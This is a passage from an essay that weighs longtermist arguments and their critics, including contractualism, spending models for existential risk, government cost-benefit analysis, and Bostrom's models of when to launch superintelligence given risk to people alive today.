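The third step is easy to defend for possible future people. Rethink Priorities points out that a man produces about two trillion sperm in his lifetime and a woman has about 350,000 eggs. Even if we knew who someone's parents would be, that particular child would have almost no chance of existing. Considered individually, possible people therefore have extremely weak claims to be saved from extinction.

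For people alive today, the result depends on how much each option lowers each person's risk of death. Suppose the donor's $10,000 buys nets for 2,000 children and lowers each child's risk by one in 1,000, which saves two lives on average. Spending the same money on AI safety would lower everyone's risk by one in ten billion, so each child's claim to a net is ten million times as strong as anyone's claim to the AI work. If a government spends $1 billion, each child's claim to a net stays the same, but the AI work now lowers everyone's risk by one in 100,000, so the child's claim is only 100 times as strong. Rethink Priorities concedes that contractualism would favor AI safety if the danger to people now alive were great enough and we could reduce it enough, but doubts that most people's estimates are that high.

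The same reasoning can also count against nets. A child who will certainly die without a $10,000 operation has a claim 1,000 times as strong as that of a child who might receive a net, so a strict contractualist would let two children die of malaria, on average, to save the one in hospital. Mogensen similarly argues that it would be absurd to save one identified patient instead of vaccinating a whole population when the vaccine would save millions of lives. He concludes that nobody should take seriously a theory that always puts the identified patient first. Rethink Priorities allows large numbers to matter when claims are nearly equal, but claims that differ a thousandfold are not nearly equal.

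People who think contractualism requires compensation for historical injustice may also wonder why charity for strangers should come first. Rethink Priorities replies with a case in which Bill has maliciously broken Ann's window and can either repair it or save a stranger, Carl, from a slow and agonising death. Bill owes Ann a repair, but he should save Carl. The far greater need of someone who has suffered no injustice can outweigh even a strong claim of justice.

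### Hupfer's objection

In most of these cases someone makes a single choice. Hupfer worries about many people making the same choice repeatedly. One donor who funds AI safety instead of bed nets hardly affects anyone's chances of receiving a net, but if most wealthy donors did the same every year, people in poor countries could lose much of the help they now receive. She calls this the Far-Future Priority Objection.

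Longtermists may reply that their projects do not seriously harm anyone today. Hupfer compares these projects to a law that does not mention a minority, Group X, but gradually directs resources away from it and towards a better-off Group Y. After ten years, Group X is much worse off. She thinks we could reasonably say that the law had seriously harmed Group X, although nobody meant to discriminate against its members or took anything they already had.

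She then presents longtermists with a dilemma. If causing serious harm is always wrong, repeatedly giving priority to the future is wrong too, and longtermism fails. If enough good can justify serious harm, the number of future lives will always be large enough to justify it, so the rule against causing such harm protects no one.

Neither side of the dilemma is quite as damaging as she suggests. An absolute rule against serious harm would forbid longtermists to abandon the poor, but it would still let them spend on the future a great deal of money that would otherwise go on luxuries. Her claim about the other side assumes that each extra dollar spent on the future keeps doing enough good to justify taking it from the poor. That depends on how quickly the best opportunities run out.

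### How many decisions, and how much money

Greaves and Tarsney distinguish two forms of longtermism, and Hupfer's objection is much stronger against one than the other. *Minimal longtermism* holds that philanthropists, talented people choosing careers and some policymakers should direct significantly more resources towards existential risks from technology. *Expansive longtermism* also holds that there are many ways to greatly improve the far future, that the far future determines which option is best in nearly every decision, and that this would still be true for decades even if more than half of the world's income went to long-term projects. Greaves and Tarsney argue that the standard case for longtermism supports only the minimal form.

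Most decisions don't offer a choice between present and future people. A transport minister cannot give the bus budget to AI safety researchers, because courts or more senior officials would block the transfer. Everyday decisions, such as what to eat for breakfast, don't include the option of negotiating a nuclear weapons treaty.

Expansive longtermists can respond that almost every decision has some effect on the far future. If someone has promised half of what is left in her bank account each month to pandemic prevention, a more expensive breakfast means a smaller donation. A nutritious breakfast might make her more productive and slightly increase economic growth, which may be good or bad in the long run but is unlikely to be exactly neutral. With 10³⁰ lives at stake, even these effects might outweigh the taste of the food. Greaves and Tarsney find this argument suggestive but inconclusive.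 If long-term projects do only 10 or 100 times as much good as the best present-day ones, such small effects could easily matter less than how much she enjoys her breakfast.

The amount of money depends on the same ratio. Greaves and Tarsney assume that the benefit of spending grows with the logarithm of the amount spent, so each doubling of the budget adds the same benefit, and the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the amount already spent. They also assume that the world spends about $1 billion a year, or 0.001% of its income, on reducing existential risk. They then ask how much more good an extra dollar does when spent on reducing that risk than when given to someone living on $500 a year.

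If a dollar spent on reducing existential risk now does ten times as much good as a dollar given to someone living on $500 a year, spending on risk should rise tenfold, to 0.01% of world income. At that point, an extra dollar would do equal good in either use. Giving everyone in the world $500 a year would take about 4% of world income, which is 400 times the spending on risk. In this model, the best division of income keeps that ratio of consumption to spending on risk. The table extends their calculation to other starting points.

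| Good done by an extra dollar on existential risk, compared with a dollar for the poorest | Best share of world income for existential risk | Left per person per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 0.25% | $12,500 |
| 100 times | 2.4% | $12,200 |
| 1,000 times | 20% | $10,000 |
| 10,000 times | 71% | $3,600 |

Even the lowest share in this model would be 250 times what the world spends on existential risk, though people would hardly notice the cost. Greaves and Tarsney report that some longtermists put the ratio at ten or less and others at 10,000 or more. In Greaves and MacAskill's example with 10¹⁴ future lives, spending on AI safety does 4,000 times as much good per dollar as bed nets. If bed nets do about as much good per dollar as cash for the poorest, the model implies spending half of the world's income on existential risk. With 10²⁴ lives, it would leave about $10,000 a year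 for all of humanity to share. Starving people cannot prevent catastrophes, so the model clearly fails long before that point, and the argument for logarithmic returns was not meant to cover such extreme budgets.

The model also assumes that people share the remaining income equally, so even if 71% of world income went to reducing existential risk, the poorest would have about seven times as much as they do now, and the rich would bear the whole cost. Hupfer's objection instead applies when the rich keep their wealth and the money for the future comes out of what they would have given to the poor. Donors who accept both Hupfer's objection and the case for long-term spending therefore have a reason to increase their total giving, rather than only move money from one cause to the other.

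Greaves and Tarsney also describe two forms that very high spending might take. In the bleak version, most people work on asteroid deflection, AI safety or counterterrorism, a few grow rice and beans to feed them, and there is almost no money for healthcare or the arts. In the more pleasant version, the best specialised projects soon run out, and the next best ways to reduce risk are good government, education and prosperity. They think the bleak version is somewhat less likely, partly because people would burn out or rebel. If it were the best option, they add, people could reject the duty to bring it about, as people reject a duty to give 99% of their income to the poor, but would probably still have a duty to move some way towards it.

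Sacrifices of this kind can also affect practices that few people regard as luxuries. In *Longtermism and its Limits*, a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, Jordan Walters notes that an American funeral costs $7,000 to $12,000, about as much as the donor's gift. He imagines a pill that would end all grief and all desire to remember the dead, freeing people to devote themselves to future generations. He thinks most people would refuse it because they believe they owe the dead something. Their reluctance suggests that a duty to the future has to be weighed against more than comfort and self-interest, though Walters recognises that it doesn't prove funerals are worth the money.

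### Crary, Torres and the politics of longtermism

Some critics object mainly to longtermism's political effects. Alice Crary's essay *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023) traces the movement to effective altruism, a philanthropic programme that began modestly in Oxford and grew to direct over $400 million a year. Her main complaint, as The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism* reports it, is that effective altruists are "perpetuating the institutions that reliably produce the ills they address". They fund measurable relief and treat work on the underlying causes of suffering as inefficient. In an April 2026 public talk, *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, Crary extended her criticism to philosophers' role in the AI industry.

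Longtermists do not have to accept existing institutions. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, suggest that the case for considering very long-term effects may be stronger for institutions than for individuals. If so, longtermists have reason to want deep reforms, and the better scenario that Greaves and Tarsney describe would require them. Crary's criticism is more convincing as an account of what donors fund. Someone who compares projects by their effect per $100 will find it easier to assess a bed net or a research grant than a political movement, even if the movement would do more good.

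In *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (Current Affairs, 2021), the philosopher Émile Torres goes further and describes longtermism as a secular religion that serves the preferences of elites. Torres quotes Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as saying that climate change will not be an existential risk "unless there's a runaway scenario". Tallinn may well be right on Bostrom's definition, but Torres fears that people who think in these terms will neglect any disaster that humanity could survive. Torres argues that reducing morality to "an abstract numbers game" makes past atrocities seem trivial and gives people a "moral excuse" to dismiss future ones.

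Torres returned to this theme in Salon (2022) after the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had set out to get rich so that he could give to charity. Torres had warned for years that longtermism could "justify" acts much worse than fraud. In the article, Torres distinguishes a radical form of longtermism from the moderate form that MacAskill defends in his book.

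The forum post *Response to recent criticisms of EA "longtermist" thinking* replies that any priority can lead people to justify harm. Someone determined to end disease and poverty might also decide to sacrifice other people's interests, including those of later generations. This is true, but no campaign against poverty can claim to save 10²⁴ lives, so a rule that gives way when enough good is at stake offers much less protection against a longtermist than against anyone else. Longtermists who want to rule out atrocities therefore need the near-absolute constraints that Greaves and MacAskill endorse, and must keep them even when a calculation seems to show that breaking them would save the future.

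Money may also affect which objections people hear. *A Harmful Idea*, a critic's reply to a defence of longtermism, alleges that researchers who criticise the movement lose their chance of jobs and grants from its institutions, and that this makes honest debate almost impossible. If true, this is a reason to give less weight to agreement among people the movement funds, particularly on questions such as the cost-effectiveness of AI safety, where Greaves and MacAskill had little besides expert judgement to go on. It does not show that any premise of the argument is false.

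## What the interests of people alive today imply on their own

Even if future people had no claim on anyone, people alive today would have a strong reason to prevent extinction, because it would kill them all. For most dangers, the interests of present and future people therefore justify the same measures and differ only in how much spending they justify. Superintelligence is the clearest exception. If it could cure ageing, a long wait for a safer version would deprive many people now alive of their chance of a far longer life, while people not yet born would lose almost nothing.

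### What a government would pay to protect its own citizens

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should do much more to prevent catastrophes "even if future generations do not matter at all". They rely on cost-benefit analysis, which American agencies already use to decide how much to spend on road safety and clean air.

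They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people. Ord estimates the risk over the next hundred years at 10% from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from nuclear war. Together, these estimates imply a risk of at least 17% over the century, or about 1.85% per decade. An average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

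Shulman and Thornley then list measures that would cost less than $400 billion over the decade. These include better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, safer laboratories, a network that checks rivers and sewage for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and research on AI safety. They judge that the package would lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans alive today, so the benefit to them alone exceeds the cost of the package.

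Most of these inputs are cautious. If the package lowered the risk by 0.5 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley think more likely, the benefits would be over five times the cost. With the department's main figure of $11.8 million a life and a discount rate of 3%, they would be over 20 times the cost. The effect on risk is the weakest input, because nobody can measure it. Shulman and Thornley defend their estimate by imagining a vast number of worlds like ours and judging that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. On their cautious figures, the package has to lower the risk by about 0.08 percentage points for its benefits to Americans now alive to cover its cost, which leaves little room for error.

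The case for preventing pandemics depends less on such judgements. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century, so cutting the yearly chance from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the measures they propose against pandemics would cost.

A donor who can help anyone in the world, and who counts only people alive today, should still buy nets, which save a life for $4,000. The package would save five million lives worldwide at about $80,000 each, or $16,000 each if it lowered the risk by 0.5 percentage points. A government that values its citizens' lives at $7 million each should buy the package, because it costs about $2.2 million for each American life it saves.

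### Where only future people would justify more

Cost-benefit analysis supports reducing risk only until a further reduction would cost more than citizens would pay for their own safety. Beyond that point, only concern for future people can justify spending. Shulman and Thornley give the example of refuges, which are well-stocked shelters whose occupants could survive a catastrophe and rebuild civilisation. A refuge would save very few of the people now alive, but it might keep a collapse from becoming permanent.

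A government that regarded the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly bad would go much further. It might pay scientists high salaries to stay out of slightly dangerous fields, or train people to live in sealed underground colonies. It would fund this by raising taxes and cutting pensions, medical care, parks and the arts. Shulman and Thornley think no democracy could adopt and keep such a policy. They propose that governments instead count what citizens are willing to pay for their moral commitments, as some American regulators already do. If Americans were willing to give an average of $5 each per year for the sake of the distant future, the total would be $1.65 billion a year, which Shulman and Thornley consider enough for extensive refuges.

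They also argue that a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as the extreme policy would, because the best measures already pass a cost-benefit test and each measure leaves less risk for the next one to remove. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, so the overall risk is 1%. Safer research would halve the first chance and better monitoring would halve the second. Either one alone removes half a percentage point of risk, but whichever comes second removes only a quarter of a point.

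This shows that returns diminish, but the remaining gains may still be large by a longtermist's standards. If 10¹⁴ lives are to come, reducing the risk by another hundredth of a percentage point is worth ten billion lives on the total view. Shulman and Thornley nevertheless want longtermists to commit to staying within the limit in politics, partly out of respect for their fellow citizens and partly because people who fear extreme demands may refuse to cooperate.

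### Present people with very long lives

A simpler reason the far future could matter to present people is that some of them might live to see it. The thesis of Gustafsson and Kosonen's *Prudential Longtermism* holds for a given person if most of the influence our acts have on her expected well-being comes from their effects in the far future, which the paper defines as starting a century from now.

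Gustafsson and Kosonen start with medicine that stops ageing. If a woman kept the death rate of an American aged 30, which is 0.13% a year, she would live for another 770 years on average. They assume she would live for another 50 without the medicine. If she is more than 8% confident that it will work for her, she can expect more years of life after the next century than during it. They call this the weak version of their thesis. The strong version requires 10,000 times as many years after the next century as during it, so her yearly chance of death would have to be one in a million or less.

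Uploading might achieve this. A single upload might not be enough even if it ran forever, because it would gradually forget the original woman, and Gustafsson and Kosonen assume that its later life would matter less to her as the connection faded. For the strong version to hold, the upload would have to keep 99.9999% of its psychology each year. But a computer can run many copies. Gustafsson and Kosonen compare one copy that lives for four years with two that live for three years each. Adding a second copy that lives for one year to the first case does not seem to make things worse for the original. Changing the lifespans from four years and one year to three years each adds a year in total, which seems better for her. If so, two copies are better than one, and her good grows with the number of copies much as value grows with population on the total view. They accept that this implies a one-person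 version of the Repugnant Conclusion.

The 8% figure shows when a person's expected years would occur, but not that she can do anything about them now. She could put off planning for the year 2900 until life-extending treatments exist, but she has to survive until then, which gives her reason both to prevent extinction and to speed up research on ageing. These two aims can conflict. Gustafsson and Kosonen note that people who accept their argument should be more willing than other longtermists to take existential risks with AI, because fast progress makes it more likely that life extension will arrive in time.

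Bostrom described this conflict in *Astronomical Waste*. If nobody then alive would survive to benefit from space settlement, he wrote, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the world's six billion people. For a person-affecting utilitarian, that would be a disaster on the scale of world poverty or disease, and preventing it would be very important but not overriding. However, he thought it unwise to put the chance of surviving to benefit below 1%, given how badly people forecast technology. Even a 1% chance of living for billions of years could be astronomically valuable, as long as extra years don't quickly lose their value.

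### Surgery or Russian roulette

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out how people alive today should trade speed against safety in developing superintelligence. He compares developing it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, whereas critics of AI development often compare it to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure their diseases and restore the old to youthful health. Bostrom counts only effects on people who already exist, and he sets aside digital minds and other matters that most educated people would find strange.

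His simplest model allows two choices, launching superintelligence now or never. If it is never launched, people have an average of 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, everyone's death rate falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which means x must be below about 97%.

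A more general formula allows for quality of life. Launching now is better for present people, in expected years weighted by quality, if

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀).

Here m₀ is the yearly chance of death without superintelligence and m₁ the chance after a successful launch, while q₀ and q₁ are the quality of a year of life in each case. Life expectancy is one divided by the yearly chance of death, so if life is equally good in both cases, the fraction is 40/1,400. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the fraction would be 40/60 and the threshold would be 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, the threshold would be 67%.

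At these thresholds, launching is no better than never launching. They do not imply that anyone should launch at a risk of 90% if a few years of work could reduce it to 50%.

### How long to wait

In Bostrom's next model, safety research cuts the risk by the same fraction every year. Waiting makes the launch safer, but more people die before it happens. With no discounting, it is best to launch when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), where r is the rate at which the risk falls. The table applies his formulas to a few cases.

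| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk at which to launch | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14 years |
| 5% | 32% | None | 9 years | 18 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waits are short when safety research is very fast, because the work is soon done. They are often short when research is very slow, too, because waiting achieves little. The longest waits occur at intermediate speeds when the initial risk is high.

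Discounting later years makes people more cautious, because it shrinks the value of the centuries they might gain. In Bostrom's formulas, a discount rate of 3% a year lowers the highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching from 97% to 44%. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait rises from eight months to 2.6 years. But if life after a successful launch is also twice as good as life now, it is best to launch at once, because impatient people want the better life soon. Bostrom also considers people for whom each extra year adds less value than the one before. Few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. Diminishing value makes people want somewhat longer waits, but it does not overturn the general result.

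Bostrom thinks safety research will probably go fastest just after the finished system exists, when researchers can test it and use it to help with their work. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is therefore to reach that stage quickly and then pause for some months or a few years. He also models tests that reveal how dangerous a system is. With such tests, the best plan is to keep working until the results are good and then launch, instead of setting a fixed date in advance.

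These models overstate how many people would die during a wait, because they assume a constant death rate of 2.5% a year. For eight billion people, that means 200 million deaths a year, whereas the 170,000 daily deaths that Bostrom cites come to 62 million a year. Among people with an average of 40 years left, most deaths come late. With the actual death rate, the best wait when the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year would be about ten years instead of eight months, and the risk at launch would be about 7% instead of 19%.

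Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, because nobody controls the date. A badly run pause could push AI work into secret or military programmes, require a surveillance system that outlasts it, or become permanent. He finds a pause by a leading developer relatively attractive, since it would end when rivals caught up, but he thinks current leads are only a few months.

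### Who gains from haste

The best date differs from person to person. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, the formula implies that someone with a 5% yearly chance of dying should want a launch as soon as the risk is below about 32%, while someone with a 0.5% chance should wait until it is below about 4%. People who are poor or unhappy also have less to lose and more to gain, so Bostrom infers that giving priority to the worse off would bring the best date forward. Although poor countries have younger populations, he reports that their people have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

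The argument reverses if a person who has reached about 70 has already had a full life and gains little from living longer. The young would then be the worst off, because they could lose most of their lives in a failed launch. Bostrom rejects this view. He thinks extra years in old age seem less valuable mainly because they so often bring illness and loneliness, which superintelligence is supposed to remove. In a study of hospital patients over 80, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

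Waiting would also be much less dangerous for people alive today if medicine slowed ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom imagines that people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will drop by 90% within five years. They could then wait 50 years for a safer launch with less risk of dying than they would face in ten years of waiting now. Readers of the paper have objected that he never estimates how likely such a slowdown is, although it could change his answer more than most of the things he models in detail.

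### Gaining wealth instead of years

The economist Charles Jones gets much more cautious results when the benefit of AI is money. *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024) models a society deciding how long to use an AI that speeds up economic growth but might end humanity. Stanford GSB, the business school where he teaches, describes an example with a 1% chance of extinction each year. According to Markus Academy's (2023) summary of his Princeton talk, that society would run the AI for 40 years, which would increase consumption 55-fold but carry a one-in-three chance of extinction.

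That result assumes that every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, however rich people already are. Jones finds that if extra consumption loses its value faster than this, the largest one-off risk people should accept falls to about 2% or less. Well-being then has an upper limit, so people who already live comfortably gain little from more wealth and would lose a great deal by dying. But the acceptable risk rises again to about 25% if AI would also halve death rates, since dying from AI is no worse for a person than dying of cancer.

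Both men's models therefore suggest that the prospect of longer life does more than that of wealth to make great risks look worthwhile. The models also treat a death from cancer and a death in human extinction as equally bad. That may be true for the person who dies, but other people live on after a death from cancer.

### Consent and concern for posterity

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström complains that Bostrom's paper measures only how long and how well people live, although people also care what happens after they die. He cares about future generations himself, and the calculation leaves that preference out. He suspects that most ordinary people, if asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept in return for living to 1,000, would reject even 1% and wonder about the sanity of the question.

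Bostrom discusses people's concern for others, but only for others who are alive. He thinks the effects of this concern roughly cancel out, because the old may want to wait for their grandchildren's sake while the young want to hurry for their grandparents'. Concern for people not yet born does not cancel out, and surveys by Coleman and colleagues suggest that it is common. If Scheffler is right that our own projects lose much of their point without successors, extinction also damages present people's lives in a way not measured by how many years they live.

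In online discussions of the paper, Bostrom has replied that he does not think the person-affecting view is correct all things considered, but that it may be one voice in a moral parliament. He adds that governments act more like defenders of their current citizens than neutral guardians of everyone who might ever live, since they spend far more on present consumption than on preventing climate change. Häggström anticipated the first reply and calls the paper's statement of its limits a "deniability clause". He thinks Bostrom is responsible for which calculation he publishes first, because policymakers may act on it.

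Working out what one view implies is normal in philosophy, and Bostrom did the same for the total view in 2003. His point about governments is weaker, because it shows that people give future generations much less weight than their own generation, not that they give them none.

Häggström also objects that the paper does not address consent. A surgeon asks the patient before operating, but a few companies or governments could launch superintelligence without asking anyone. He concedes that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, but he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree first. Someone who favors launching sooner could reply that waiting also imposes a risk on people who did not choose it, such as a dying patient who would gladly accept the risks of superintelligence. People on both sides have a claim to be heard, which is a reason to decide together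 rather than leave the decision to those building the system.

### Killing 97% of people so that 3% can live longer

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk in his models could also stand for the share of humanity that dies when someone launches superintelligence. One reader of the paper based an objection on this, using the example of a deal that is certain to kill 97% of people and lets the other 3% live for 1,400 years. Average remaining life would rise from 40 years to 42, so the deal is an improvement by the standard of the simplest model, though nearly everyone would find it monstrous. Yet for anyone who cares even slightly about the future, a 97% chance of killing everyone seems worse, because the survivors of the deal could have children and rebuild.

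Bostrom gave three replies. The simplest model shows only that life expectancy rises at any risk below 97%, not that a 97% risk is acceptable, and his later models include much that it leaves out. There may also be a moral difference between killing people chosen at random and allowing technology to advance, even if the results are equally good. Finally, even if everyone had the same chance of surviving beforehand, the deal would lead to very unequal outcomes, while a launch that kills everyone or no one would not.

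The third reply explains why someone might object more strongly to the deal than to the gamble. The second is less convincing, since people who launch a system they think may kill everyone are doing more than allowing progress to continue. In response to the first, the critic pointed out that the more elaborate models can also favour large risks. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, present people do best to launch when it is still 32%.

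People alive today would not have to give up much to be considerably safer. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, launching at the best time for them carries a 19% risk. If they were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations, they could wait about 11 years and launch with a risk of about 6%.

### How much weight on future people changes the answer

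This illustration, which is not in Bostrom's paper, adds future people to his simplest model. Without superintelligence, the eight billion people alive today have 40 years left each, or 320 billion years in total. After a successful launch, they have 1,400 years each, or 11.2 trillion in total. Another 10¹⁴ people will later live for 70 years each, or 7,000 trillion years in total, unless a failed launch kills everyone now. For the moment, suppose this future is certain if nobody launches and stays the same size after a successful launch.

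If a year of a future person's life counts for a hundredth as much as a year of a present person's, the future is worth 70 trillion years. Never launching is then worth 70.3 trillion years for certain and a successful launch is worth 81.2 trillion, so the two choices are equally good when the risk is about 13%. The middle column of the table shows the same calculation for other weights. The last column shows the results if, without superintelligence, there is a 10% chance that another catastrophe will end humanity after everyone now alive has died, and a successful launch would remove this danger.

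| Weight of a future year of life | Acceptable risk if the future is otherwise safe | Acceptable risk if there is a 10% chance of losing it anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 97% |
| 0.001 | 60% | 64% |
| 0.01 | 13% | 22% |
| 1 | 0.16% | 10% |

Ord's estimates imply a 20% chance of existential catastrophe if people build human-level AI this century. Suppose launching such an AI carried that risk and the future were otherwise safe. Someone who gave future people's years of life 0.001 times the weight of present people's should then prefer launching now to never launching, but someone who gave them 0.01 times the weight should not. Both weights are far from equal treatment. With 10²⁴ lives ahead, even a weight of one in a million would lower the acceptable risk to about one in six million.

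Other threats to humanity change the acceptable risk of launching superintelligence most for people who care most about the future. For someone who gives the future full weight, a 10% chance of losing it anyway raises the acceptable risk from 0.16% to slightly over 10%, because the launch replaces one threat with another of about the same size. If superintelligence left the other threat in place, the acceptable risk would still be below 0.2%.

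The choice between now and never also leaves out the option of waiting, and the two sides disagree most about how long to wait. Suppose again that the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, and keep Bostrom's death rates. For people alive today, the best wait is eight months. Someone who gives 10¹⁴ future lives full weight should wait about 78 years, until the risk has fallen to about one in 19,000, although six in seven of the people alive today would die before then. If humanity also faced a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, as Stern assumed, and a successful launch would end that risk, this person's best wait would be about 29 years, and the risk at launch would be about 1%.
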